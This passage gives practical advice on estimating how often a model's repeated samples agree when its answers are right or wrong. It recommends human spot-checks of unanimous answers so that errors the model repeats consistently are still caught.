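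The team also needs to estimate the figures in the Bayes example for its own model and questions, because rates from elsewhere may not apply. To do this, it can label a random set of answers as right or wrong, with refusals and ambiguous questions in separate categories, and measure how often the samples agree in each group. The set has to be fairly large, because if the samples agree for 25 of 100 wrong answers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 34%.

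Human checkers should also review some of the answers on which all samples agree. A team that reviews only disagreements will never find out how many false answers the model repeats in every sample. In the example, a random check of 100 unanimous answers would turn up about 11 errors.
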